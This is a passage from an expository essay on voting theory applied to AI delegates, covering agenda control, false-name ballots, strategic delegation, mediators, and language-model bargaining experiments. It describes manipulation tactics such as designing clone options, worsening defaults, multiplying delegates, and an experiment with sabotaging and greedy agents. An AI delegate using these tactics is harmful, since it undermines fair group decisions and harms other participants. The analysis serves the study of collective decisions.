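A clone-proof rule removes both incentives. Under such a rule, adding or removing clones never changes whether one of them wins or whether any other option wins. Instant-runoff voting is clone-proof, as are several rules based on head-to-head margins. In the example with twelve voters, instant-runoff voting first eliminates the copy of x and transfers its two votes to x. It then eliminates z, whose three votes also go to x, and x beats y by eight votes to four.

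However, nine of the twelve voters in the example prefer the copy to x. Instant-runoff voting prevents the pair from losing to another option because of a split vote, but it picks the wrong member of the pair. Berker and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter condition, composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose the best group of clones first and then the best option within it. Most of the established clone-proof rules they tested fail this condition. They found a variant of one such rule, Ranked Pairs, that meets it, and they describe how to adapt any rule that treats all options alike.

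Berker and colleagues also show that a clone-proof rule gives candidates no reason to withdraw strategically if their preferences about one another depend only on how closely they resemble one another as clones. Running is then each candidate's best choice, whatever the others do. Candidates may not believe this, though. Berker and colleagues point out that American parties still hold primaries before some instant-runoff elections, even though running several candidates would not reduce the party's chances.

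The more serious weakness where delegates are involved is that options count as clones only if every voter ranks them next to each other. Suppose a delegate proposes a second coast house that costs £50 more than the first. If even one household ranks the lake between the two, the houses aren't clones and the guarantee doesn't apply. A delegate that knows the other households' preferences could design the copy to make this happen.

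### An unlimited supply of proposals

So far, the options have come from a short list. If proposals can vary in several respects at once, a single agenda-setter can lead a majority to an outcome much further from the default. Suppose delegates A, B and C must divide £90, and each votes for whichever of two proposals gives its principal more. A controls the agenda, and the default is an equal split.

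| Proposal | A | B | C | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | £30 | £30 | £30 | – |
| First | £45 | £45 | £0 | A and B |
| Second | £60 | £0 | £30 | A and C |
| Third | £88 | £1 | £1 | A and B |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and after three votes A has almost all the money. The third proposal would have passed with the same votes even if it had wasted £10 by giving £70 to A, £10 to B and nothing to C.

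McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when options vary in more than one dimension, a series of majority votes can typically lead from almost any option to almost any other. He assumed only that preferences change smoothly and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore reach virtually any outcome, including one that is worse for everybody than some available alternative.

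The existence of a path doesn't mean that an agenda-setter will find it or have time to follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving a group towards the centre of its members' views is much easier than moving it away, and they expect most plausible agendas to end near the centre. Dividing money is an unusually favourable case for the agenda-setter because any two people can always gain by taking from the third. However, software would make it easier to search for a path.

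Looking ahead does not necessarily protect voters either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) analyses an agenda setter who makes each proposal after seeing the previous vote. If, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer, then with enough rounds the setter always gets that favourite, whatever the default and however far ahead the voters look. The setter has less power when the agenda is fixed in advance.

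The three-delegate cycle shows why. Suppose A is the setter, z is the default, and there are two rounds. A first proposes y. If y passes, A will propose x next, and x will beat y. If y fails, A will propose it again in the last round, and it will beat z. Delegates who look ahead therefore treat the first vote as a choice between x and y. A and C prefer x, so they pass y, and x wins in the next round. If everyone votes sincerely instead, A and B pass y, and x still wins in the next round. A therefore doesn't need to know whether the others are looking ahead, as it would if the order were fixed beforehand.

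One possible remedy is to guarantee a vote on every request, so that any delegate can have any option put against the current leader. This works if there is a Condorcet winner and people vote sincerely, because someone who wants that option can request it and no later option will beat it. In the cycle, every option loses to another. C can answer x by requesting z, A can answer z with y, and y loses to x again. The requests could go on forever, and if the group sets a deadline, the advantage shifts to the delegate with the last request.

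### A single proposer and the default

In a model that Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978, one party makes a single proposal and the others can only accept it or fall back on the default. Suppose three households are choosing the length of a shared holiday by majority vote. Their ideal stays are 4, 6 and 12 nights, and each likes a stay less the further it is from its ideal. If they cannot agree, they get a 2-night stay that someone has already booked. Only the delegate of the household that wants 12 nights can make a proposal.

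The household in the middle, which wants 6 nights, decides the vote. Stays of 2 and 10 nights are each four nights from its ideal, so it is indifferent between them. If it accepts when indifferent, the proposer can offer 10 nights and win with two votes, but cannot get 11. In an open contest, 6 nights would have beaten every other length.

A bad default gives the proposer more power. If the default were 5 nights, the proposer could get at most 7, but if it were no holiday, the proposer could get its full 12. A proposer gains from making the default worse, for instance by letting the existing booking lapse before the vote.

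The proposer also needs to predict accurately what the household in the middle will accept. If it thinks that household wants 7 nights rather than 6, the proposer will offer 12, lose the vote and end up with 2. The household in the middle can exploit this by having its delegate claim that it wants only 4 nights. If the proposer believes the claim, it will offer 6, which is what the household actually wants. Researchers have since run similar games in which language models play the proposer.

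Guaranteeing a vote on every request works much better here than in the cycle. The delegate in the middle can request a vote on 6 nights, which beats the proposer's 10 by two votes to one. Open nomination alone would not be enough if the proposer could still decide which nominations reach a vote.

### Several delegates from one principal

Controlling who votes can be as effective as controlling the options. If C's delegate misses the deadline in the three-delegate cycle, x ties with both y and z, but y still beats z. B gains because its favourite, y, is now the only option that beats another. In the same way, A gains from B's absence and C gains from A's. A short deadline or a lost connection can help one household even when nobody casts a false ballot.

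Adding voters is even easier when delegates are software. Suppose the group has dropped z, so x leads y by two votes to one. If B's principal sends two more delegates under invented names, y wins by three to two. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can ever gain by casting extra votes under other names, so majority rule isn't false-name-proof even with two options.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies which rules avoid this problem among those that treat all options alike and never reward voters for staying away or casting extra votes. Every such rule chooses an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks one of them if every ballot prefers it, or flips a coin if the ballots disagree. In the three-delegate cycle, the ballots disagree about every pair, so each option wins a third of the time. *Optimal False-Name-Proof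 Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) notes that with only two options, even a vote of 100 to 1 leads to a coin toss.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study rules that don't use chance under a weaker requirement, which covers only exact copies of a voter's own ballot. If extra copies never help a voter, and voting never hurts one, then adding a copy can never change the result, so a hundred identical ballots must count the same as one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no such rule can treat all options alike. For example, when two voters disagree about two options, swapping the options' names leaves the same pair of ballots, but a rule that treated the options alike would have to change the winner.

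A group can make extra votes useless when it is choosing a package of items and each voter's view of an item doesn't depend on the rest of the package. It can include an item if at least one voter wants it, or only if all of them do. Extra votes add nothing because one vote is enough to include an item under the first rule or exclude it under the second. Three households could safely use the second rule to decide which paid excursions to book together, but each household would have a veto.

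Making extra votes expensive also helps. For two options, Wagman and Conitzer give a rule under which a unanimous group gets its choice. Otherwise, the leading option wins with probability ½ + *c* × (its lead in votes), capped at 1, where *c* is the cost of one extra vote as a share of what winning is worth. An extra vote raises a voter's chance of winning by at most *c*, so it is never worth buying. With *c* at 0.15, an option that leads by five votes to two wins 95 per cent of the time. As the electorate grows, close results become rare, and the rule almost always selects the majority's choice.

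But running one more software delegate may cost almost nothing. If *c* is 0.001, a lead of two votes to one gives the majority's option only a 50.1 per cent chance. Voters can also share the cost. In a tie of two against two with *c* at 0.15, the two supporters of one option can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent by each casting an extra vote. Each then gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found a rule that prevents this too, but it responds much less to the votes. With *c* at 0.1 and each option supported by between a third and two thirds of a very large electorate, it chooses the minority's option at least 40 per cent of the time.

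Checking identities is therefore the more promising remedy, and the organiser may not have to check everyone. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) describes a method in which the organiser tests whether selected groups of ballots come from different people and discards some of them if they don't. The paper also works out how much checking is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Three households who know each other can allow one delegate each. In an open group, the check has to identify the principal and not just the program, because one person can run many distinct programs and many people can legitimately use the same one. Even a perfect check doesn't stop someone from paying other people to register delegates and vote as instructed.

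### Options that delegates invent during the talks

Most of these results assume that the potential options exist before the process begins. Studies of control also assume that the chair knows how every voter ranks every option, including those not yet on the list. If a delegate invents a new option halfway through, nobody has ranked it, and the chair must guess how it will fare. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note that control problems that are hard with complete information stay hard when information is incomplete. The reverse need not hold, so a problem listed as easy in the table may be hard in a live negotiation. A delegate who can invent options is also no longer limited to the 1,024 subsets of the original ten.

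Planning ahead also becomes harder if someone can always propose another option. The delegates in the cycle work out their first vote by reasoning backwards from the last one, but with new options always possible, no vote is certain to be the last. The theorem about strategic withdrawal likewise concerns a single decision about whether to enter, made before voting starts. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* mentions later work in which candidates may enter or withdraw in each round until the list settles, which may never happen.

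New options can also change what the group is deciding. When the three households are choosing only the length of their stay, the median of 6 nights beats every alternative. A delegate could then propose packages that combine a number of nights with a division of the cost. A household that wants a longer stay can offer to pay part of another's share, and two households can shift costs onto the third. The options now vary in more than one dimension, and a majority may prefer some package to 6 nights with the cost split equally. A delegate that would have lost a vote on nights alone can therefore gain by adding the question of cost, even if its proposal is honest and every other delegate is free to reply.

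## Models of what people tell their delegates

The results on false ballots and on control take the voters' preferences as given. A software delegate, however, acts on the preferences its principal describes to it. The principal may leave things out or describe preferences they don't hold, and may have reason to do so even if they trust the delegate completely.

### Sending a delegate with different aims

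In 1956 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by sending a representative who cares less about reaching a deal. The representative has little to lose if the talks fail, so the other side must offer more. Economists call this strategic delegation. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) contrasts this argument with later work on elections, which reached the opposite conclusion. A majority looks for partners who ask for little in return, so voters may prefer a representative who is keener on a project than they are. Harstad's model includes both effects, and the voting rule is one of the main factors in which is stronger.

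Suppose the Bakers, the Coles and the Dunns are considering hiring a boat on holiday, and all three households must agree. Each would gain £300 after paying its share of the cost. Their delegates can arrange payments between households, and they divide the total gain equally, based on what the households tell them. If all three households are honest, nobody pays anybody. But if the Coles tell their delegate that they would gain only £150, the total gain appears to be £750, or £250 each. The Bakers and the Dunns then each pay the Coles £50, so the Coles end up with £400 and the others with £250 each.

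Under majority rule, two delegates can hire the boat without the third household's consent and charge that household up to some limit, say £100. If all the instructions are honest, each household is equally likely to be left out. The two in the majority get £350 each and the third gets £200. The Coles' reluctant delegate is now a less attractive partner, so the other two delegates leave it out and the Coles get only £200. If the Coles instead tell their delegate that the boat is worth £310, the delegate is sure of a place in the majority and the Coles get £345.

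Harstad's full model has very many districts, and a randomly chosen proposer builds the majority from the delegates who value the project most. A larger required majority leaves fewer outsiders to charge and more members to share the proceeds, so a place in the majority is worth less and principals send more reluctant delegates. They also send more reluctant delegates if the proposer can keep more of the gain, but they send keener ones if outsiders can be charged more.

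If principals negotiated in person, unanimity would be the best rule in this model, because it would make the group take everyone's costs into account. When they negotiate through delegates, unanimity leads every principal to send a reluctant delegate. If all three households understate the boat's value by £150, none gains an advantage. If the price then rises by £200 per household, their delegates will refuse a boat that would still leave each household £100 better off. Harstad therefore recommends requiring a majority smaller than unanimity.

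Two of the model's assumptions fit software imperfectly. The model assumes that everyone can observe a delegate's aims, which is plausible for a politician with a public record but less so for a program with private instructions. A delegate gains nothing from being reluctant if the others don't believe it is. Harstad also considers representatives who make local decisions. A biased representative then does damage at home, which limits how far principals distort their choice of representative. A household can avoid that damage by writing new instructions for every negotiation.

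### The digital representative game

Principals may also give a delegate incomplete information simply because explaining what they want takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this problem for two people who each use a language model as a delegate. Each person's preference is a single number θ, such as how sociable they want a weekend to be. The language model starts with a prior μ, its general estimate of what people want. Each person then chooses how much to reveal, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). If a person reveals α, the position that their delegate states is on average

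λ(α)θ + (1 − λ(α))μ.

The weight λ on the person's true preference rises with α, but each further piece of information raises it by less. The cost of revealing information starts at zero, rises more and more steeply, and becomes infinite at full revelation, so nobody tells their delegate everything. The group adopts the average of the two stated positions. Each person's loss is the squared distance between their preference and the decision, plus the cost of what they revealed.

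Suppose two people want 80 and 30, the prior is 50, and their delegates give their preferences weights of 0.5 and 0.8. The delegates state 65 and 34, and the decision is 49.5. With full information, it would have been 55. The person who wants 80 loses influence because their delegate knows less about them. These weights are illustrative and would not be an equilibrium if informing a delegate were equally burdensome for both people. Chen and colleagues prove that, in that case, the person further from the prior reveals at least as much as the other, because the delegate's initial guess suits that person less.

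If the other person reveals nothing, revealing something is worthwhile only if the square of one's distance from the prior exceeds a threshold. This threshold, which Chen and colleagues call the trigger price, is the cost of the first bit of information divided by the weight it adds. The model therefore has equilibria in which nobody reveals anything, in which only the person further from the prior does, and in which both do.

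When the two people are on opposite sides of the prior, each one's information moves the decision away from the other, who responds by revealing more. When they are on the same side, each benefits from what the other reveals and can save effort. The table shows the equilibria for the functions in Chen and colleagues' simulations, where λ equals α, the cost is −ln(1 − α) and the trigger price is 1. Positions are measured from the prior.

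| The two preferences | Share revealed | Decision by delegates | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.67 each | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and −3 | 0.89 each | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.81 and 0 | 1.2 | 2 |

The two people who both want 3 get 2, because each relies partly on the other to inform the delegates. The pair on opposite sides get 0, as they would in person, but their effort is wasted because the decision would also have been 0 if both had revealed nothing. When the preferences are 3 and 1, the person who wants 1 tells their delegate nothing and gets a decision of 1.2, which they prefer to the 2 they would have got by taking part.

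Such a gain always leaves someone else worse off. Averaging the true preferences minimises the sum of the squared distances, so delegates can at best match that total. They can still be worthwhile if they save enough effort. For the pair who both want 3, delegates reduce the total loss only if taking part in person would add more than about 2.1 units to each person's loss. For the pair on opposite sides, the threshold is about 2.2. A more capable language model lowers the trigger price, so that people with unusual preferences benefit too.

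Chen and colleagues prove these results mathematically and illustrate them with simulations, but don't test them on people or actual language models. The model also covers only two people, one dimension and one way of combining positions.

### Exaggerating to a delegate

People in this model can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose they could lie, and the person who wants 80 claimed to want 100. Their delegate would then state 75 instead of 65, and the decision would rise from 49.5 to 54.5, closer to what the person wants. The lie would largely make up for the information the delegate lacks, since full information would have produced a decision of 55.

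The other person can lie as well. If the one who wants 30 claims to want 0, their delegate states 10 and the decision falls to 42.5, which is worse for the person who wants 80 than if neither had lied. Each point that the person who wants 30 exaggerates moves the decision by 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the other person, because the delegates apply different weights. A principal who has told a delegate more therefore has more to gain from deceiving it. This assumes that the delegate believes false information as readily as true, but one that has seen years of its principal's bookings might notice that a false claim contradicts them.

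Averaging encourages people to exaggerate because every report affects the average. Median voting removes this incentive when people vote for themselves and their preferences are single-peaked, but it may not when delegates vote on incomplete information. Suppose the three households want to spend £800, £1,000 and £1,500, and each delegate gives equal weight to its household's wish and a prior of £900. The delegates state £850, £950 and £1,200, so the median is £950. The household that wants £1,000 can correct this by telling its delegate £1,100. Its delegate then states £1,000, which becomes the median, as it would have been if all three households had voted honestly for themselves.

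### Misinforming a delegate that votes well

A principal can also gain by misinforming a delegate, even when the delegate makes no mistakes. This is an inference from applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to the whole path from instructions to outcome, and nobody has proved it for software delegates.

Suppose each principal gives their delegate a ranking of the options, and the delegates then bargain and vote, perhaps tactically, to choose one. If the delegates' methods are fixed and don't involve chance, the whole process turns the principals' rankings into a winner, so it is a voting rule in the theorem's sense. Under the theorem's conditions, then, unless one principal dictates the result, some principal will sometimes do better by giving their delegate a false ranking.

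*Mediators and Truthful Voting* (Peleg and Procaccia, 2020) restates the theorem in terms of Nash equilibrium. For delegates, this means that a principal can sometimes gain by misinforming their own delegate even when all the other principals are honest with theirs. The problem remains when principals give instructions in prose, because Gibbard's result on game forms covers any kind of message.

For example, majority preferences form a cycle if the principals of delegates A, B and C rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, respectively. When the group votes on y against z and then on the winner against x, delegates who look ahead elect z, the worst result for A's principal. If this principal instead tells A that the ranking is y, x, z, then y would beat x in the final vote. B anticipates this and votes for y rather than z in the first vote, so the group elects y, which A's principal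 truly ranks second.

A could not have achieved this with honest instructions, even though it votes strategically, because it would have had to promise to support y against x, and the others would have known that it would prefer x when the time came. The false ranking commits the delegate, as sending a reluctant negotiator does in Schelling's argument. Openly ordering A to support y against x would work equally well and require no lie. But if the delegates vote sincerely on their instructions, the false ranking backfires, because an honest one would have given A's principal x.

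Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study the same problem in repeated games. Each user enters private information into a software agent, which learns from experience how to respond to the other agents. In one example, two firms each tell their agent their production cost, and the agents choose how much to produce. If only one firm understates its cost, its agent produces more, the other firm's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's true profit rises by an eighth. When both firms choose their lies in response to each other, they overproduce, and each earns 28 per cent less than if both had been honest.

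Lying can leave both players better off. In another example, a player has one action that is best whatever the other player does, and earns 2 if both are honest. By overstating the value of its other action to its agent, the player can earn close to 3.5. If the opponent then lies too, the two earn about 3 and 4, so each does better than if both had been honest.

In a companion study of auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan report that users of learning agents gain by misinforming them in a second-price auction, where honest bids are always best, but prefer to tell them the truth in a first-price auction, where honest bids are not best. Although auctions are not group votes, the results suggest that a strategy-proof voting rule may not guarantee honest instructions if the same delegates meet repeatedly and adapt to one another.

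Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different results. By Gibbard's 1977 theorem on voting with chance, honesty can then always be a principal's best strategy only if the whole process is equivalent to a lottery over one-person decisions and choices between two fixed options. The best strategy here is the one that gives the best result on average, given how strongly the principal prefers one option to another. A negotiation in which several delegates influence a choice among many options will rarely be equivalent to such a lottery, so random output does not generally make honesty safe, though it may make a profitable lie harder to find.

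### Delegates that share one model

Chen and colleagues assume that both people use the same system, so both delegates have the same prior and may make the same mistake. Suppose two people both want 60, and each delegate states the average of its principal's preference and a prior of 50. Both delegates state 55, so the decision is 55. If one delegate had a prior of 70 instead, the delegates would state 55 and 65, and the decision would be 60. Using models from different companies helps only if their priors differ in ways that offset one another, and they may not if the companies trained them on similar material.

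A shared prior also gives the company that supplies the model influence over decisions. In the example with preferences of 80 and 30, raising the prior from 50 to 60 moves the decision from 49.5 to 53, although neither person has changed their mind or their instructions. This influence is neither manipulation nor control in the technical sense. It most affects people who have told their delegates little.

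The same prior may make delegates easier to predict. The two people's preferences are 50 points apart, but their delegates' stated positions are only 31 points apart. A rival that knows the prior can guess fairly well what a delegate will say, and the guess gets better the less the delegate's principal has revealed. In this model, telling a delegate more makes it more accurate and harder to predict. That could help protect a household from a rival whose false ballot works only if its forecast is right.

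A shared model could also help a principal who wants to misinform their own delegate. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that such a principal has to understand how both their own delegate and the others will respond. If all the delegates use the same method, the principal can study the others by experimenting with copies of their own. None of these models tests whether a language model predicts copies of itself better than it predicts other language models.

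### Handing the decision to a mediator

Some researchers propose letting participants hand their choices to a common mediator, which acts only for those who agree to use it. Peleg and Procaccia apply this idea to voting. In one of their examples, three voters use Borda's rule to choose among five options. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c, d, e; voter 2 ranks them b, a, c, d, e; and voter 3 ranks them d, c, b, a, e. If all vote honestly, b wins with nine points to eight for a. Voter 1 can change the winner to a by reporting a, e, c, d, b.

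Suppose voters 2 and 3 have given their votes to a mediator, which will report the ranking e, d, c, b, a for both of them if voter 1 submits a dishonest ballot. Option e, which voter 1 ranks last, would then win with 11 points. Knowing this, voter 1 has no reason to lie. Voters 2 and 3 also rank e last, so they might hesitate to carry out the threat themselves, but the mediator would do so automatically.

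This protection depends on the strong assumptions that everyone's preferences are common knowledge, that the participants fix the punishment in advance, and that the mediator can at least see who has refused to use it. If the mediator learned the preferences only from the principals, voter 1 could join, give it a false ranking and go unpunished. A mediator may also be unable to punish a large coalition. In a plurality vote among five people, three who agree on an option will win whatever the mediator does with the other two votes. Peleg and Procaccia show that some other rules withstand coalitions, including a family that they call feasible elimination procedures.

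In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mediators with language models in social dilemmas. In these games, each player does better by being selfish, but all do better if everyone cooperates. The mediator's full plan is public. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, it can cooperate for both players if both hand over their moves, and if only one does, defect for that player. Handing over the move is then never worse than playing for oneself. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a suitable mediator can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, and everyone acting selfishly is still an equilibrium in these dilemmas.

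The researchers tested six configurations of language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored the results from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The average was 0.07 without any mechanism, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with enforceable contracts for payments between players. An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 0.24 with a mediator. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned more, the average with a mediator rose to 1.00. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and chose one by approval voting, which could be open to tactical voting in a group with conflicting interests.

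A mediator also needs suitable aims. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train a mediator to maximise the participants' total benefit and assume that it is benevolent. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators*, by Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, considers a less favourable case, closer to that of three households with rival delegates. A group is choosing where to place a facility, and people can take part only through intermediaries, each of which pursues the combined interest of its own clients. The paper examines how much society loses through the intermediaries' strategic behaviour.

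Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* proposes intervening earlier, when people choose which delegate to use. In one of its invented examples, two parties to a contract each choose between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one, and one party can also add a tool for checking market prices. Without intervention, both choose the cheap model and that party adds the tool, which gives each a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform banned the tool, both parties would still choose cheap models, but their total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47.

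Madmon and Tennenholtz also use data from bargaining between pairs of language models, now several generations old. When they restricted both sides to one company's Gemini models and excluded an outdated version, the parties' total benefit in equilibrium was about 11 per cent higher than with a free choice among 13 models. Leaving the outdated version on the list created a second equilibrium, which was worse than the one under free choice. Recommending pairs of models and rewarding both parties for following the recommendation raised the total by about 30 per cent, at a cost of about 10 per cent of the original total. These figures are for two-party bargains on a platform that wants to increase the parties' total benefit. A platform that sells its own models may have other reasons to restrict the choice.

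Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can discourage innovation and may leave some participants worse off. In their contract example, banning the tool raises the first party's payoff from 3.90 to 4.62 but lowers the second party's to 3.85, so the second party would have reason to refuse. People may also be reluctant to give up control. In the trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, only 19 per cent of participants preferred a delegate, while 44 per cent preferred an adviser.

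## Simulated committees in which one agent chooses the proposal

A sole proposer has to predict which plans the others will accept. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, put language models in this position. In each game, one model played three delegates through separate calls, each told to get the highest payoff for its own principal. In the main experiments, one delegate asked for a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. If the offer won enough votes, the principals received the payoffs it specified. Otherwise, they received the default.

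### One offer under two voting rules

The first game in Ali's final experiment had four plans, one of which was the default.

| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third delegate | Who gains over the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the requester asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 | all three |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | proposer and third delegate |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | all three |
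| Default | 41 | 42 | 42 | – |

The offer needed a unanimous vote. The requester, whose principal would have lost nine points under the offer, voted against it and the other two voted for it, so everyone got the default. The proposer's principal ended up with 41 points, 10 fewer than under the requested plan and 16 fewer than under the other compromise.

Under majority rule, the same offer would have passed by two votes to one if each delegate had voted for the outcome that gave its principal more points. The proposer's principal would have received 77 points and the requester's 33. The proposer left both compromises off the ballot, and whether this helped or hurt its own principal depended on the voting rule.

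A proposer that forecast the votes correctly would offer the 77-point plan under majority rule and the 57-point compromise under unanimity. It would ignore the request in both cases. Unanimity only guarantees that the requester does no worse than the default, and the compromise that is better for the proposer gives the requester 11 points less than the plan it asked for.

The final vote in this game is between only two outcomes, the offer and the default, so an agent gains nothing by casting a false ballot. Any advantage the proposer has comes from choosing which offer goes to the vote.

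The offered plan has the highest total payoff, 181 points, compared with 169 for the requested plan. If principals could have paid each other, a transfer of 10 of the proposer's 77 points to the requester would have made the payoffs 67, 43 and 71, leaving all three better off than under the default. Ali's delegates could not make such transfers.

### Majority rule and unanimity compared

Ali compared the two rules using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 12 games where the delegates had conflicting interests. Each game had eight plans, and exactly one was a mutual gain. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two delegates each named an alternative, and the proposer then made its final offer. Ali played the ending of each game twice, once showing the proposer only which plans the others had named and once also showing it their messages. This gave 24 final votes under each rule.

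Under majority rule, the delegates passed 15 of the 24 offers, and every one of them left one principal worse off than the default. Under unanimity, they passed only two, both of which benefited all the principals. In six other games, where one plan suited everybody, the delegates adopted that plan every time under both rules.

Unanimity therefore prevented harm mostly by preventing agreement. Across all 18 games, the worst-off principal still did better under unanimity, by an average of 5.11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. At least one delegate voted no in each of the 15 harmful majority deals, so requiring three votes would have blocked them all if the proposer had made the same offers.

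The other two delegates also overlooked the compromise. Under unanimity, they had 24 chances to name it as an alternative and never did. The proposer put it to a final vote twice. Reading the others' messages made no clear difference to how much the proposer conceded.

To find out what went wrong, Ali returned to the records of these games and asked the proposer for new final offers. Some requests included an aid that listed how many principals would gain from each plan and how many votes an offer needed. The aid also included an instruction to assume that delegates vote for a gain and against a loss. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the proposer chose the compromise once with the standard instructions and nine times with the aid. Evidently, the proposer could find a plan that could pass when it had a forecast of the votes. However, nobody voted on these new offers, and the aid combined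 several kinds of help.

### Showing the proposer who would gain

Ali then ran games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from Alibaba. Each game had four plans arranged as in the table above, and a plan could pass only by unanimous vote. The delegate whose principal would lose from the proposer's favourite plan made a public request. Ali gave this request to two copies of the proposer, along with the full payoffs and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many principals would gain from each plan.

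| What the proposer offered in 60 games | Without the counts | With the counts |
|---|---|---|
| The compromise that the requester had asked for | 4 | 17 |
| The compromise that paid the proposer more | 2 | 14 |
| A plan that would harm the requester's principal | 54 | 29 |
| Offers that passed | 6 | 31 |

The requester asked for its preferred mutual gain in all 60 games. Across both conditions, the delegates approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the delegate whose principal stood to lose vetoed all 83 harmful offers. The counts raised the share of games that ended in a mutual gain by 41.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 18.8 to 58.5). In an earlier set of 60 games, agreements rose from 1 to 37 with the counts, but only the copy with the counts also received the reminder about three votes.

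These improvements start from a very low base. Two of the four plans were mutual gains, so a proposer choosing at random would offer one in 30 of 60 games on average. The model did far worse than random choice without the counts and about as well with them. A proposer that predicted the votes and served its own principal would have chosen the compromise that gave it more in all 60 games. The model chose it twice without the counts and 14 times with them, compared with an average of 15 for random choice. Ali also points out that a proposer with the counts could succeed by picking any plan marked with a three, without thinking about votes.

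The experiment does show that the proposer controlled which plans reached a vote. In 56 of 60 games without the counts, it passed over a requested plan that would have benefited everyone, and no other delegate could put that plan to a vote. But the experiment does not show that the proposer used predicted votes skillfully, because it usually left its own principal with the default. The model may simply have picked the plan with the highest payoff for its principal without considering how the vote would go.

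Under majority rule, that habit could be mistaken for shrewd agenda-setting. In the Qwen games, the proposer's favourite plan benefited two of the three principals, so it would have passed a majority vote whether or not the proposer had considered the others. For the same reason, the 15 deals that GPT-4.1 got passed under majority rule are not good evidence that it predicted the votes. In separate tests, models have to predict votes and exploit those predictions.

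The voters' perfect record was also partly due to the study's design. Ali showed each voter what its principal would receive from the offer and from the default, so it only had to compare two numbers. The model had also passed a screening test, which a smaller Qwen model failed, that required it to reject all six losing offers when its vote was decisive. A household's delegate would have to work out what an offer was worth and might make more mistakes.

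Ali's paper is a single-author preprint. Ali changed the design in response to earlier results and made no statistical adjustment across the series of studies. Within each study, one model played every role. The payoffs were known, the list of plans was fixed, and agents in the Qwen games could name a plan in a request but not argue for it. Ali tested the counts with binding votes on only one model and only under unanimity. Under majority rule, the same information might help a proposer find the most profitable plan with two winners and one loser.

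Guaranteeing a vote on every requested plan would have put a mutually beneficial plan on the ballot in all 60 games of the final experiment. Ali did not test this procedure, and delegates might make different requests if they knew each one would be voted on.

### Greedy and sabotaging negotiators

Earlier experiments let delegates talk more. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six language-model agents negotiate over a large building project. The main game is adapted from HarborCo, which *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) describes as a teaching exercise with six parties and five issues. The parties include a developer, a ministry that funds the project, a workers' union and an environmental group. Each has private scores for the possible terms and a private minimum score that a deal must reach.

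The terms can be combined into 720 packages, and any agent can suggest any of them during 24 rounds of talks. The developer alone then makes the final proposal. The agents do not vote on it. Instead, a program checks it against each party's private minimum. The proposal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the developer and the ministry, and 55 packages do. The other agents can influence the developer's choice, but they cannot veto a package that meets this test.

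Abdelnabi and colleagues told some agents to be greedy, meaning they should get as much as possible for themselves while still seeking a deal. In other games, they told one agent to sabotage the talks. All the agents in the table below ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

| Instructions to the agents | Successful final proposals |
|---|---|
| All compromise | 81% |
| The developer is greedy | 27% |
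| One party that wants restrictions on the project is greedy | 57% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| All are greedy | 26% |
| One saboteur chooses its own victim | 63% |
| One saboteur has an assigned victim | 58% |

Greed did the most damage in the developer, the agent that made the final proposal. One greedy developer reduced the success rate almost as much as six greedy agents did. Like Ali's proposers, it asked for too much and left everyone without a deal. A less capable developer also hurt the group. When the developer ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 and the others on GPT-4, the success rate was 50 per cent, partly because the developer often proposed packages below its own minimum.

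Greedy agents without this power sometimes did well. In one negotiation, the parties converged on the package that gave the greedy agent its highest score. In another, the developer conceded so much that its final proposal gave it only 49 of the 55 points it needed. The developer seems to have counted on a 10-point bonus for unanimous approval. An agent can therefore gain by influencing the proposer, but it gets nothing if the proposer concedes too much for the deal to count.

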